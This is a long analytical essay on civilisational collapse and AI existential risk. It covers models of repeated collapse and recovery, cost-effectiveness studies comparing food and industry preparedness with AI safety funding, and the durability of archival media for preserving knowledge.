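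Some people have argued that a collapse would make humanity more likely to survive AI. This is likely to be more persuasive to people who expect AI to go badly now, because they need to assume a smaller improvement in the rerun. A collapse leaves existential risk unchanged when *p₂* equals (*p* − *u*)/(1 − *u*). If *u* is 5% and *p* is 10%, *p₂* has to be 5.3%, so the rerun has to be about half as dangerous. If *p* is 50% instead, *p₂* has to be 47%, so the rerun only has to be slightly safer.

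A commenter on *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* argued in 2022 that a massive shock, such as a nuclear war that halted economic progress for decades, might be one of the few remaining ways to survive AGI. The commenter reasoned that poverty would slow the building of advanced AI more than safety research, which needs far less capital, and that a smaller population would support fewer AGI projects, with less pressure to race. The post itself suggests that a collapse could delay AI development by decades or centuries while theoretical safety work continued.

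But safety research would collapse too. A society without industry could spare few people from farming, and any who worked on safety would be doing mathematics on paper. Much current safety research consists of tests on working AI systems, which would be impossible without computers. The argument holds only if theorists make real progress under these conditions and their work reaches the people who eventually build AGI. If nobody did the research, a 300-year delay would only postpone the problem.

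The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the similar idea that slower growth would leave more time for reflection, but finds that faster growth also helps, by making people prosperous enough to think about distant risks and better able to monitor new technology. It also considers whether a shared danger could bring rivals together, as a shared task did for two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp in the 1954 Robbers Cave experiment. Unlike a collapse, though, that task didn't kill people or destroy their food. The centre thinks conflict more often leads to further conflict.

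A collapse might also leave survivors with worse values, and it would probably kill billions of people. No plausible estimate of *p₂* changes that. Another commenter on the 2022 post bluntly asked why others shouldn't worry that someone with this belief would try to cause such a shock. The question was reasonable, because a claim about what might follow a catastrophe can sound like a reason to want one.

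This is not an argument for wanting a collapse. Suppose the chance of losing the long-term future is 50% without a collapse (*p*) and 40% after a recovery (*p₂*), and the chance of never recovering is 5% (*u*). The formula then gives a collapse a benefit of 7 points, but that benefit depends on the gap between *p* and *p₂*, which nobody knows how to measure, while the deaths would be certain. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that even if the calculation favoured catastrophes, people should never support them, because so many others care deeply about preventing them, and should look for ways to improve the future that everyone can accept. *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* calls hoping for a disaster callous and says it distracts people from preventing one. Anyone who thinks humanity needs more time before AGI can argue for a pause, which would preserve both the researchers and their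 computers.

### Chance and ignorance

MacAskill's formulas treat the risk in each passage as independent of what happened in earlier ones. One reader objected that this is right only for some kinds of risk. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Each has a 50% chance of landing tails on the first toss. If both land heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of tails on the next toss, but the other coin must have two heads, so its chance of tails is zero.

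The danger from AI could be like the trick coin, in that either ordinary training methods are enough to make superintelligent AI safe or nothing people are likely to try would work. If so, a civilisation that has survived developing it once has learned that the problem is the easy kind, and its descendants would survive developing it again. Rebuilding after a collapse would therefore repeat risks that depend on chance, but not risks that came only from not knowing how hard the problem was.

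Another reader replied that most real cases are a mixture, because people are unsure how large the element of chance is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI safety is impossible, in which case every passage fails, and that otherwise each passage has a 5% risk of failure. Their overall risk estimate for the first passage is just under 10%. If humanity survives it, they can rule out the impossible case, and their estimate for a rerun falls to 5%. Sisyphus risk is then about half what the simple formula gives.

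MacAskill accepted the objection and added that the danger from pandemics seems to depend more on chance than the danger from AI does, which makes pandemics relatively more important if a recovered civilisation faces these risks again. He also argued that if the danger from AI is fixed in advance, today's safety research can't reduce it either, so the objection lowers the value of that research too. A further reply pointed out that if people can't change the danger from AI and it is low, other threats to the long-term future deserve more attention.

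The objection has much less force against a collapse that comes before AGI, because nobody has yet seen how AGI turns out. In the mixed example, people in the rerun would face the same risk of just under 10% that people face now, having learned nothing about whether AI safety is possible. If the outcome depends only on a fixed fact about AI, *p₂* equals *p* however wise or foolish the rebuilt society is. A rerun could be safer or more dangerous only if the outcome depends partly on what people do.

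### Models with many collapses

A rebuilt civilisation could collapse again, and its prospects might change from one attempt to the next, which a single value of *p₂* can't represent. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* therefore divides the future into states. After a catastrophe, people may be extinct, struggling to survive, preindustrial, or industrial but not yet able to wreck their own civilisation. The later states are the time of perils, a multiplanetary state with at least two self-sustaining settlements, and an interstellar state, which the post treats as lasting safety.

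The states and the probabilities of moving between them form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. With these probabilities, we can calculate the chance of eventually reaching safety from each state. A civilisation that recovers from a collapse still has to reach safety, so the long-term loss from the collapse is today's chance of reaching safety minus the chance from the state the collapse leaves people in.

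The simplest version, the cyclical model, gives every civilisation the same prospects at the same level of technology. In the decay model, the probabilities also depend on how many collapses have already happened. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose each passage through the time of perils has a 60% chance of success, a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of collapse, and people recover from 95% of collapses. In the cyclical model, the chance of eventual success is 84% now and 80% after a collapse, a drop of about 4 percentage points. In a decay model where the chance of success falls to 40% on the second attempt and 20% on the third, with no fourth, and the chance of collapse rises to match, the chance of eventual success is 74% now and 47% after a collapse, a drop of 27 points.

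The main reason to expect such a decline is that each civilisation uses the most accessible resources first. The post suggests that coal and oil might help the first rebuilt civilisation but probably not later ones. Phosphorus, which crops can't grow without, could run out around the second or third civilisation. The post's rough calculation puts reserves at 260 to 1,390 years of present use, enough for perhaps 2 to 14 civilisations if each spends a century or two in the time of perils.

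A simulation in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) shows the same dependence on resources. In a scenario built around repeated collapse, civilisation collapses and recovers three times in 1,000 years if no more than 15% of its resources return after each fall. It goes through up to eight cycles if resources deplete quickly and recover poorly, and doesn't collapse at all if they deplete slowly and recover well. These results follow from the simulation's rules and aren't evidence of how often real civilisations collapse. Three recoveries in 1,000 years would also be quick compared with most of Rodriguez's range for a single recovery.

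A funder's priorities depend on how fast humanity's prospects decline with each collapse. If they decline quickly, humanity will run out of attempts long before it runs out of time, so leaving survivors resources that many civilisations can reuse would achieve more than helping them rebuild faster. A nuclear war that burned cities full of scrap metal would also be worse than a pandemic that left them standing. If prospects hardly decline and humanity has hundreds of attempts, small but lasting damage matters more, because a pollutant that lowers the chance of success by a few tenths of a per cent would do so in every attempt.

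The most detailed version of the model tracks progress through the time of perils year by year, so it can include setbacks much smaller than a collapse. The post's example is a depression that delays progress by ten years. If the annual risk of collapse is 0.2%, ten more years of exposure lower the chance of getting through without a collapse by about 2%. If a collapse would reduce the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression lowers the expected value of the long-term future by about 0.4%.

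A later calculator built on these models lets people enter their own probabilities. The table shows three sets of results for a collapse to preindustrial technology.

| Inputs | Chance of reaching lasting safety now | Chance after the collapse | Cost as a share of the cost of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, by the calculator's creator | 38% | 22% | 44% |
| David Denkenberger's | 62% | 45% | 27% |
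| Optimistic, by the calculator's creator | 70% | 59% | 17% |

All three shares are higher than the one-twentieth that the simple formula gives when *p₂* equals *p*. The pessimistic inputs are closer to the creator's best guess, but the creator acknowledges that all the inputs are guesses. The table is useful mainly because it shows how pessimistic someone must be about later attempts before a recoverable collapse comes close to being as bad as extinction.

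The models also represent AI only roughly, which is a serious gap for a funder comparing preparedness with AI safety research. A civilisation's prospects in the models barely depend on its history, so one that rebuilds after 500 years has the same prospects as one that takes 10,000, even though the longer wait would give forests time to regrow and carbon dioxide time to leave the air. The models also count every interstellar civilisation as an equal success, whatever life is like for the people in it.

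### The values of the civilisation that returns

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that recovery means regaining the capacities needed for a viable human future, not necessarily recreating present institutions. By that standard, a fully recovered civilisation could be much crueller or much kinder than the present one.

A small difference in values could outweigh everything in the earlier table. If *u* is 5% and both *p* and *p₂* are 10%, a collapse costs 4.5 points. If the future after a recovery is also 10% worse on average than the one it replaces, the cost rises to about 13 points. If it is 10% better, the collapse brings a gain of about 4 points. MacAskill suspects that this effect is at least as large as the effect on existential risk, but he isn't sure of its direction.

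A recovered civilisation might have worse values than ours, because the present world is unusually democratic and liberal by historical standards and another run of history would probably turn out less so. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a severe catastrophe a roll of the dice on how society develops. It thinks technology is more likely to return than democracy, because military competition forces countries to adopt new technology but not to hold elections. China is already technologically advanced without being democratic.

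The worlds that collapse may also tend to be freer and more divided than others, because a powerful world government might prevent the wars that cause collapses. Preventing a collapse would then preserve a better-than-average society.

MacAskill says others have challenged him on this and that he doesn't find the case very strong. He also sees an obvious bias, since people raised in liberal democracies are likely to think history has gone well. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that societies which include many people in government keep innovating, while those run for the benefit of a small group eventually stop growing. If they are right, any society that gets as far as building AGI again is likely to be fairly open. Rebuilders could also study which old institutions had failed, and no entrenched interests would be defending them.

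The stakes are higher if AGI makes the values of its time permanent, because a harsh society might otherwise improve after a few centuries, as some have before. The values that matter most would then be the ones people hold when they build AGI, perhaps long after the collapse. A funder today has little influence over those values, but can do more to make the first years after the collapse less desperate. People with enough food and some working local government have less reason to hand power to whoever controls the guns.

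Some people reject the assumption that humanity's recovery would be good for the long-term future. The Center on Long-Term Risk prioritises reducing suffering, and fears that a civilisation that spread through space would create enormous suffering. Its essay therefore doesn't generally endorse disaster shelters or other measures to help humanity recover, except perhaps where they also keep society stable in lesser disasters. A funder who shares that view could still store food to save lives, but wouldn't count rebuilding civilisation as a benefit.

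## Do cost-effectiveness studies favour preparedness over more research?

Two papers by David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce estimate how much good the next dollar would do in preparedness and in AI safety research. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021) covers a worldwide failure of electricity and the industry that runs on it. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022) covers famine, especially after a nuclear war. Both papers conclude that the first money spent on preparedness does more good than further money for AI safety.

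The authors have a stake in the answer. Denkenberger directs ALLFED, which does most of this preparedness work, and two of his three co-authors have ties to it. Two of the four have also published on AI safety. Anyone can check their arithmetic, but most of the inputs are personal judgements, which a stake can influence.

### What the money would buy

If industry stopped worldwide, stored food would last a few months, and repairs would probably take longer than that. Farming without machines or factory-made fertiliser could still feed everyone, according to Denkenberger and colleagues, but much of the food would be far from the people who needed it. They propose having untrained people test instructions in advance for tasks such as making water safe, building hand tools and converting cars so that animals can pull them. They also propose that governments plan where people should move.

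The instructions also have to reach people after the internet fails. The plan includes about $5 million for ten shortwave radio stations able to transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers, all with backup power. This would put a receiver within about 40 kilometres, or a day's travel without motors, of 80% of the world's population. The whole plan would cost $30 million to $50 million. Protecting electricity grids against solar storms and nuclear pulses would be better, but would cost about $20 billion for the United States alone and perhaps $100 billion worldwide.

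Resilient foods are foods that people can produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived a nuclear war would starve if smoke then blocked the sun for five years. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would leave more people hungry now. Denkenberger and colleagues would instead pay for research, pilot plants and response plans. They assume that most factories would still be running, so resilient foods would mainly stop a nuclear winter from turning into a collapse.

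### The chain of estimates

Both papers calculate the good done per dollar by multiplying four numbers and dividing by the cost. The four numbers are the yearly chance of a disaster, the number of years the preparations stay useful, the share of humanity's long-term potential that the disaster would destroy, and the share of that loss that preparation would prevent.

Each paper does this with two sets of inputs. For loss of industry, model 1 combines Denkenberger's estimates with a poll of people at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and model 2 uses Sandberg's estimates. For resilient foods, one model uses a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses Sandberg's estimates. The table gives the average inputs for a worldwide loss of industry and a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The last row is the product of the four rows above the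 cost row.

| Average input | Industry, model 1 | Industry, model 2 | Foods, survey | Foods, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster per year | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 25 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Share of long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% | 30% | 20% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million | $40 million |
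| Long-term potential saved | 0.5% | 0.004% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Nobody knows these inputs precisely, so the authors give each one a range and use Monte Carlo modelling. A computer picks a random value for every input from its range, works out the good done per dollar, and repeats this up to 32,000 times. The reported 88% confidence that preparedness is better means that it beat AI safety in 88% of these draws. The figure doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong. A reader of the draft on the EA Forum called its claim of "99%-100% confidence" crazy, and the authors agreed to present it as an output of the model.

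For loss of industry, the average value of a dollar spent on preparedness is about 200 times as high in model 1 as in model 2. The biggest reason is that the models differ by a factor of 13 on the share of the loss that preparation would prevent, compared with a factor of only about three on the chance of the disaster. So whether preparation would work matters more here than how likely a collapse is.

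The main forecasts of war and pandemics suggest a range of 0.06% to 0.2% a year for *h*. Sandberg's 0.09% for a loss of industry is within that range, and Model 1's 0.3% is above it. Both estimates of the lasting harm, 7% and 16%, are close to the earlier calculation that a collapse before AGI could be one-twentieth to about a sixth as bad for the long-term future as extinction. The survey's 42% for nuclear war is much higher, even though not every nuclear war would cause a collapse.

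The poll behind model 1 was crude. It offered ranges instead of exact numbers, and half of the respondents chose "10% to 100%", which was counted as 30%. Someone who thought a loss of industry would destroy 12% of humanity's potential therefore counted the same as someone who thought it would destroy 90%.

Both papers also include smaller disasters that cut the world's food or industry by about a tenth. The surveyed researchers estimated, on average, that a sudden 10% food shortfall would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg estimated 0.03%. One example in the survey question was a volcanic eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. Humanity lived through that disaster without obvious lasting damage, so 13% seems far too high. It is also about the same as the figure used in model 1 for the loss of all industry. The difference between the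 estimates matters because such shortfalls account for about half the value of resilient foods in the survey model and almost none in Sandberg's.

Denkenberger and colleagues use the Cold War to estimate how much preparation might add to the danger of nuclear war. Nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20% after studies of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll roughly tenfold. From this they calculate that a food backup plan would lose about 1% of its benefit through larger arsenals, and the models use 4% and 0.4%. The calculation is based on a single reduction in arsenals that had several causes, including the Soviet Union's shortage of money, but even a 20% loss would hardly affect the comparison with AI safety.

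### How the papers value AI safety

Both papers use nearly the same model of AI safety, adapted from work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. The average existential risk from AI in the model is about 5.5%, and the model assumes that 500 safety researchers will be working by the time dangerous systems arrive. Doubling safety work would avert about 3% of bad outcomes, reducing the risk from 5.5% to roughly 5.3%.

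With logarithmic returns, the first extra researcher achieves about 1.4 times as much as the average of the 500 extra researchers. Each new researcher also brings others into the field, for a total of 2.3 researchers, and costs $6 million over a career. Multiplying these averages gives a reduction in existential risk of about two percentage points for every $10 billion. The value of AI safety is estimated at the point where the field has already spent $3 billion, which is also what 500 careers would cost at $6 million each.

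The most questionable input is the assumption that doubling safety work would avert 3% of bad outcomes. The paper gives a range of 0.1% to 10% for this figure but does not test how much its conclusions depend on it. Someone who thinks the figure is 30% should value AI safety ten times as highly. Using Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI would nearly double that value again.

### What the papers found

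Each cell below shows how much expected good a dollar of preparedness does compared with a dollar of AI safety, followed by the share of draws in which preparedness did better. "First money" means the next dollar at the time of the calculations, when spending was less than $100,000 on loss of industry and less than $1 million on resilient foods. "Last dollar" means the last dollar of the planned budget.

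| Inputs | First money | Average dollar | Last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, model 1 | 5,000 times; over 99% | 100 times; 95% | 20 times; 88% |
| Industry, model 2 | 20 times; 99% | 0.2 times; 76% | 0.05 times; 50% |
| Foods, survey | 400 times; 98% | 20 times; 92% | 6 times; 84% |
| Foods, Sandberg | 100 times; 99% | 10 times; 97% | 4 times; 93% |

The abstracts differ slightly from these results. The abstract on industry gives both 88% and 50% for the 30 millionth dollar, but the paper's text gives Sandberg's 50% for the 50 millionth. The abstract on resilient foods gives 86% and 95% for the 100 millionth dollar instead of 84% and 93%. It also gives 99% for the first money in both models.

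The percentages can mislead a funder because they ignore how much more good one option does than the other. In Sandberg's industry model, the average dollar for preparedness beats AI safety in 76% of draws but does only a fifth as much expected good. To see how this can happen, suppose preparedness always does 1 unit of good, while AI safety has a 25% chance of doing 20 units and otherwise does nothing. Preparedness does more good 75% of the time, but AI safety does five times as much on average. A funder who wants to do the most expected good should use the ratios of expected good. By that measure, the last dollar in Sandberg's industry model should clearly go to AI safety, even though the paper reports a 50% chance that preparedness is the better use of it.

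When Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues posted *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* on the EA Forum, they wrote that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total. This is consistent with their results, because they compare almost untouched fields with AI safety, which has already spent $3 billion.

The papers assume logarithmic returns, so we can calculate how much could be spent on preparedness before it loses its advantage over AI safety. If the next dollar for preparedness is 20 times as valuable as one for AI safety when spending is $100,000, the two are equal at about $2 million. The same calculation gives $500 million for model 1, $100 million for resilient foods with Sandberg's inputs and $400 million with the survey's. These totals are all well below $3 billion, but they differ by a factor of 250. The papers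 are therefore much better evidence for spending a little more than for any particular budget.

Little money has gone to this work, and ALLFED had trouble raising funds in 2025. Even according to Sandberg's industry model, the world should have spent about 20 times as much on preparing for a loss of industry as it had by 2021.

### Three outside evaluations

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, chose *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* as its first paper to evaluate. David Reinstein (2023), in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, introduced the evaluators as Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst; Anca Hanea, who studies how to combine expert judgements; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist. Bates, Hanea and Janzwood (2023) gave the paper overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Janzwood, a friend of Sandberg's, said he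 wasn't qualified to judge the modelling.

Bates made the most serious criticisms. He thought the paper should have compared resilient foods with doing nothing, because a mediocre project can look excellent next to a poor enough alternative. If the model undervalues AI safety, every ratio in the table is too high. He concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper alone.

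The authors replied that they had never meant to argue for such a move. They chose AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and they wanted to show that resilient foods also deserve investment. They also compared resilient foods with the last dollar spent by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. The source they cited estimated that this spending saves one world per $200 trillion, and they calculated that resilient foods would be about 10,000 times as cost-effective. A gap that large could mean that donors have missed a remarkable opportunity, but over-optimistic inputs would also produce one.

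Bates also questioned the logarithmic returns. If the main task is to invent a food that works, the first dollar achieves nothing and almost all the value comes when the project is complete. The authors answered that the money pays for separate steps, some of which are cheap. For example, they had made progress the previous year in identifying which foods could feed the most people at the lowest cost. This is a reasonable reply for resilient foods, where even the average dollar beats AI safety by a factor of 10 or more. Bates's objection matters more for Sandberg's industry model, where the average dollar does worse than AI safety, so preparedness wins only if a small part of the plan would achieve far more than its share. Printing instructions for making farm tools and giving them to the owners of protected radios might do that, but building half a radio network probably wouldn't.

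Several inputs came from very few people. Eight of the 32 researchers surveyed replied, including two of the paper's authors, and four of the eight had ties to ALLFED. Bates thought the authors should have checked whether the result held without those four, and he described the model with Sandberg's inputs as effectively a survey of one person. The authors said Sandberg had not seen the survey model's inputs. The similar total he reached is still weak support for that model, because he is a co-author and he assumed far less harm and a much longer period of usefulness.

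Bates doubted the cost estimate most. He called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. The model seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and to assume that supply chains would survive. The authors agreed that their estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They also said that the original figure covered only work done before the disaster. For comparison, the international network of research centres behind much of the Green Revolution in farming spent $7.1 billion over 30 years, though its task of breeding new varieties of many crops was much bigger. If resilient foods cost ten times Sandberg's estimate, the average dollar spent on them would do about as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety.

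In a milder shortage, companies might develop resilient foods without any donations. Bates pointed out that if these foods were cheaper than ordinary food in a crisis, whoever could make them would earn enormous profits. According to the paper, however, companies that make protein from gas or sugar from plant fibre aren't planning for global catastrophes. A donor could pay them to work out how to convert a fish-feed factory to human food within weeks, which nobody is paying them to do now.

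All three evaluators commented on how the paper treats uncertainty. Hanea noted that the authors hadn't tested whether a differently structured model would give a different answer. They replied that an earlier version counted only collapses without recovery, and that they had since added other ways a disaster could harm the long-term future. Janzwood thought a policymaker could mistake "84% confidence" for the result of an experiment.

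The studies measure robustness by counting how many inputs must be set to the pessimistic end of their ranges before AI safety comes out ahead for the first money spent. The count is three or five for resilient foods, and seven or four for loss of industry. Bates objected that this assumes the ranges are wide enough. Sandberg's industry model multiplies its inputs, so a single input that is 20 times too high would erase the advantage of the first money spent.

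He also criticised the lack of a discount rate, the yearly reduction that economists usually apply to future costs and benefits. The authors said adding one would be valuable future work. It would probably matter less for choosing between preparedness and AI safety than for deciding whether to fund either, since discounting the distant future would shrink most of the benefits of both.

### Do the results hold in 2026?

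Hanea and Bates both asked about the assumption that nuclear war and AI are independent. At a *c* of 5%, the chance of a collapse before AGI lowers the value of AI safety research by 5%, which is tiny compared with the ratios above. The arrival of AGI affects the value of preparedness much more. Denkenberger and colleagues say AGI would cut short the usefulness of resilient foods, either by destroying humanity or by providing technology that makes the preparations unnecessary.

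Sandberg assumed that the preparations would stay useful for about 75 years on average. The Metaculus median for AGI is about six years away. If AGI would end their usefulness and has a constant yearly chance of arriving, that average falls to 8.6 years, and the 20-year period in his industry model falls to 7.8 years. If AGI is as close as Lifland and colleagues think, the preparations would be useful for less than two years on average, and many wouldn't be ready in time.

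AI safety budgets have grown, however, which shifts the comparison towards preparedness. The 2022 paper put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone gave nearly three times that to AI in 2025. If the field eventually spends $9 billion instead of $3 billion, its next dollar will be a third as valuable, assuming logarithmic returns.

The chance of nuclear war is also open to dispute. Sandberg's estimate starts from a broad prior belief and 77 years without a nuclear war, a record too short to rule out either a high rate or a very low one. The survey model uses an analysis of how false alarms could start a war between the United States and Russia. It leaves out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, so its estimate may be too low. Shulman and Thornley cite Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States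 and Russia, and Metaculus's estimate of 11% for a thermonuclear war before 2070, or roughly 0.26% a year. Their own estimate for a full-scale war is only about 0.03% a year, and Ord's is 0.05%.

The next table applies these changes to Sandberg's inputs, which seem more credible than the survey's on how much harm each disaster would do. The numbers are the expected good from a dollar of preparedness relative to a dollar of AI safety.

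| Assumption | Foods, first money | Foods, last dollar | Industry, first money | Industry, last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 100 | 4 | 20 | 0.05 |
| AGI has a median arrival six years away | 11 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.02 |
| AI safety spends $9 billion | 300 | 12 | 60 | 0.15 |
| Nuclear war has a 0.05% chance per year | 10 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.05 |
| All three | 3 | 0.14 | 23 | 0.06 |

With all three changes, the first money spent on preparedness still does more good than money spent on AI safety, but the last dollar for resilient foods does much less. The total worth spending on resilient foods falls from about $100 million to $3 million or $4 million, while the total for loss of industry stays at about $2 million. ALLFED has also spent more since the papers appeared. If total spending on resilient foods has grown fivefold, the next dollar spent on them does about 0.7 times as much good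 as a dollar spent on AI safety.

With the survey's inputs, preparedness would still be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly because of the doubtful estimate of a 13% loss from a small food shortage. A higher risk of war or of an engineered pandemic would also strengthen the case for it. Preparations might remain useful after AGI arrives if civilisation is still vulnerable to the setbacks that worry MacAskill. However, the AI safety model may underestimate what further research can achieve.

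For the foundation with $10 million, these results support a grant of perhaps one or two million dollars for the cheapest preparations, if nobody else has already funded them. They don't support moving most of its money out of AI safety. Some of the grant could pay for testing the inputs that matter most, such as how quickly a real factory could switch to making food. The authors also recommend using some of the early money to learn whether more spending is justified.

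### Counting only people alive now

All of these comparisons depend on guesses about how a disaster would affect the distant future. Preparedness also saves people alive today, which is easier to estimate. Denkenberger and colleagues cite earlier work that put the cost of saving a life by preparing for a 10% food shortfall at $0.20 to $400. For nuclear winter, counting only American lives, the range was $1 to $20,000. Their model of AI safety gives $16 to $12,000. They compare these figures with $900 to $7,000 for the global health programmes that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had assessed. The estimates for resilient foods rely on the doubtful costs that Bates criticised, but even at ten times the cost, preparing for a food shortfall would compare well with these health programmes.

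Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should approach catastrophes this way. People who care greatly about the long-term future often argue for preventing catastrophes because extinction would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, because many voters don't share its premise and because, taken seriously, it would justify forcing people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk.

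Governments already use cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a policy costs with what people would pay for its benefits. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that the United States should spend much more on measures such as better protective equipment, safer laboratories and prototype vaccines, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on concern for the distant future.

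A rough calculation shows how easily a preparedness programme could pass such a test. Suppose the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 0.05%, a programme stays useful for eight years, and a war would kill 190 million Americans. The expected number of American deaths over those eight years is then about 760,000. If the government values each life at $10 million, a $100 million programme is worth its cost if it prevents ten of those expected deaths, or about one in 76,000. The programme could pass even with a small chance of working, but it would fail if it made war even slightly more likely.

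The same test excludes some measures that a worried funder might want. Shulman and Thornley say refuges do little for people alive today, so governments should pay for them only as far as voters are willing to support the long-term future. An archive that nobody opens for a century also does little for people alive today.

Preparedness and AI safety may also both pass a cost-benefit test, so passing doesn't show which to choose. A government can fund everything whose benefits exceed its costs, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to pick the best. Persuading a government to plan for food shortages could therefore achieve more than a foundation's own grants for food research, and it wouldn't require taking $100 million from AI safety.

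## Can stored knowledge help survivors rebuild?

Storing knowledge looks cheap compared with feeding people through a nuclear winter. All of English Wikipedia fits on a phone, and a well-made book can last for centuries. But survivors can build from stored instructions only if the instructions survive and someone finds them, can read them, and can follow them with the tools and skills at hand.

In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dartnell described a windmill of medieval design that uses magnets and copper wire to generate electricity. He thinks people could easily recover the medieval part, and that the rest is fairly simple for anyone who knows how electricity and magnetism are related. If a foundation printed plans for this machine and sent them to libraries, some copies would burn or rot, and others would sit in abandoned cities. A copy in English might end up in a valley where nobody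 reads English. Even a reader with a perfect copy would need magnets, copper wire, insulation for the wire, and enough skill in carpentry and metalwork to keep a shaft turning smoothly.

If the chances of getting past these four obstacles are 80%, 50%, 90% and 30%, the plans lead to a working generator about 11% of the time. These figures are invented, but multiplying them shows where effort would help most. Making the plans indestructible would raise the total only to 13.5%, while doubling the chance that survivors can follow them would raise it to about 22%.

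### How long the media last

Most of the world's information is on media that last a few decades at best. Flash drives store each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away without power, so a consumer drive may start losing data after a few years on a shelf. Hard drives keep their magnetic data longer, but their moving parts can seize up. According to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*, CD-ROMs last a few decades and backup tapes have a notional life of 30 years.

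GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, chose photographic film for its long-term archive. The company Piql makes the film, which has silver compounds on a polyester base, much like microfilm. New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive* reports that the film can last up to 1,000 years, according to Piql's simulated ageing tests.

The film has not been observed for 1,000 years, so its claimed lifetime is extrapolated from ageing tests, in which technicians heat the material and measure how fast it decays. If decay doubles in speed for every 10°C, a year at 120°C does as much damage as 1,024 years at 20°C. If the speed rises by a factor of only 1.8 for every 10°C, the same year is equivalent to about 360 years. A small error in the measured rate makes a large difference to the claimed lifetime. The tests also cover only slow decay, not the risk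 that the film is flooded, stolen or discarded by a new owner who needs the shelf space.

Glass has the longest claimed lifetime. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes using very short laser pulses to mark 301 layers inside a glass plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. One plate holds 4.8 terabytes, or about two million printed books, and ageing tests suggest the marks would last more than 10,000 years. Nature Asia gives that figure for storage at 290°C, so they should last far longer in a cool room.

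Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, says that cheaper borosilicate glass can also store data, at about 2 terabytes per plate, and that Microsoft completed the research in 2025. The laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

| Medium | Claimed lifetime | What a reader needs | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash drive without power | A few years before losses may begin | A computer | Known leakage of charge |
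| Hard drive without power | Perhaps decades | A computer, and possibly repairs | Experience |
| Backup tape | 30 years | A tape drive and a computer | Notional rating |
| Durable paper | Centuries | Eyesight | Old books that survive |
| Archival film | Up to 1,000 years | A lens for text; a scanner and computer for data | Extrapolated from ageing tests |
| Micro-etched disk | Thousands of years | A microscope | Its makers' description |
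| Glass | Over 10,000 years | A special microscope and machine-learning software | Extrapolated from ageing tests |

Laser-etched glass lasts longest but is the hardest medium to read, and a society that can build a reader for it doesn't need instructions for a windmill. For a long dark age, a better compromise is a micro-etched disk, which can be read with a microscope. The best-known example is the Rosetta disk, on which the Long Now Foundation has recorded thousands of the world's languages. Dartnell made usable glass in a weekend from beach sand, seashells and soda ash, and he thinks the Romans could have built a microscope if someone had told them how. For the first generations after a collapse, though, paper is probably the best medium.

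### One copy in a mountain or a million on phones

Copying a digital file costs almost nothing, so the knowledge in it can outlast any one device. People can keep copying it to new devices for as long as somebody makes them.

Suppose *N* phones hold the same collection and nobody makes new copies. If phones last ten years on average and fail independently at a constant rate, the chance that at least one still works after *t* years is 1 − (1 − exp(−*t*/10))^*N*. With a thousand phones, there is an even chance that all have failed within 73 years. With a million, that takes 142 years, so a thousand times as many copies adds only about 69 years. Real phones would probably do worse, because batteries and other parts wear out with age, though people could gain time by copying files to unused devices in warehouses.

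Rodriguez's best guess was that a full recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years. Digital copies alone could last only through the shortest recoveries in that range. They would be much more useful if some region could make memory chips again within a few decades of the collapse. Even after a worse collapse, they would give people time to find out which pages they needed and copy those onto paper.

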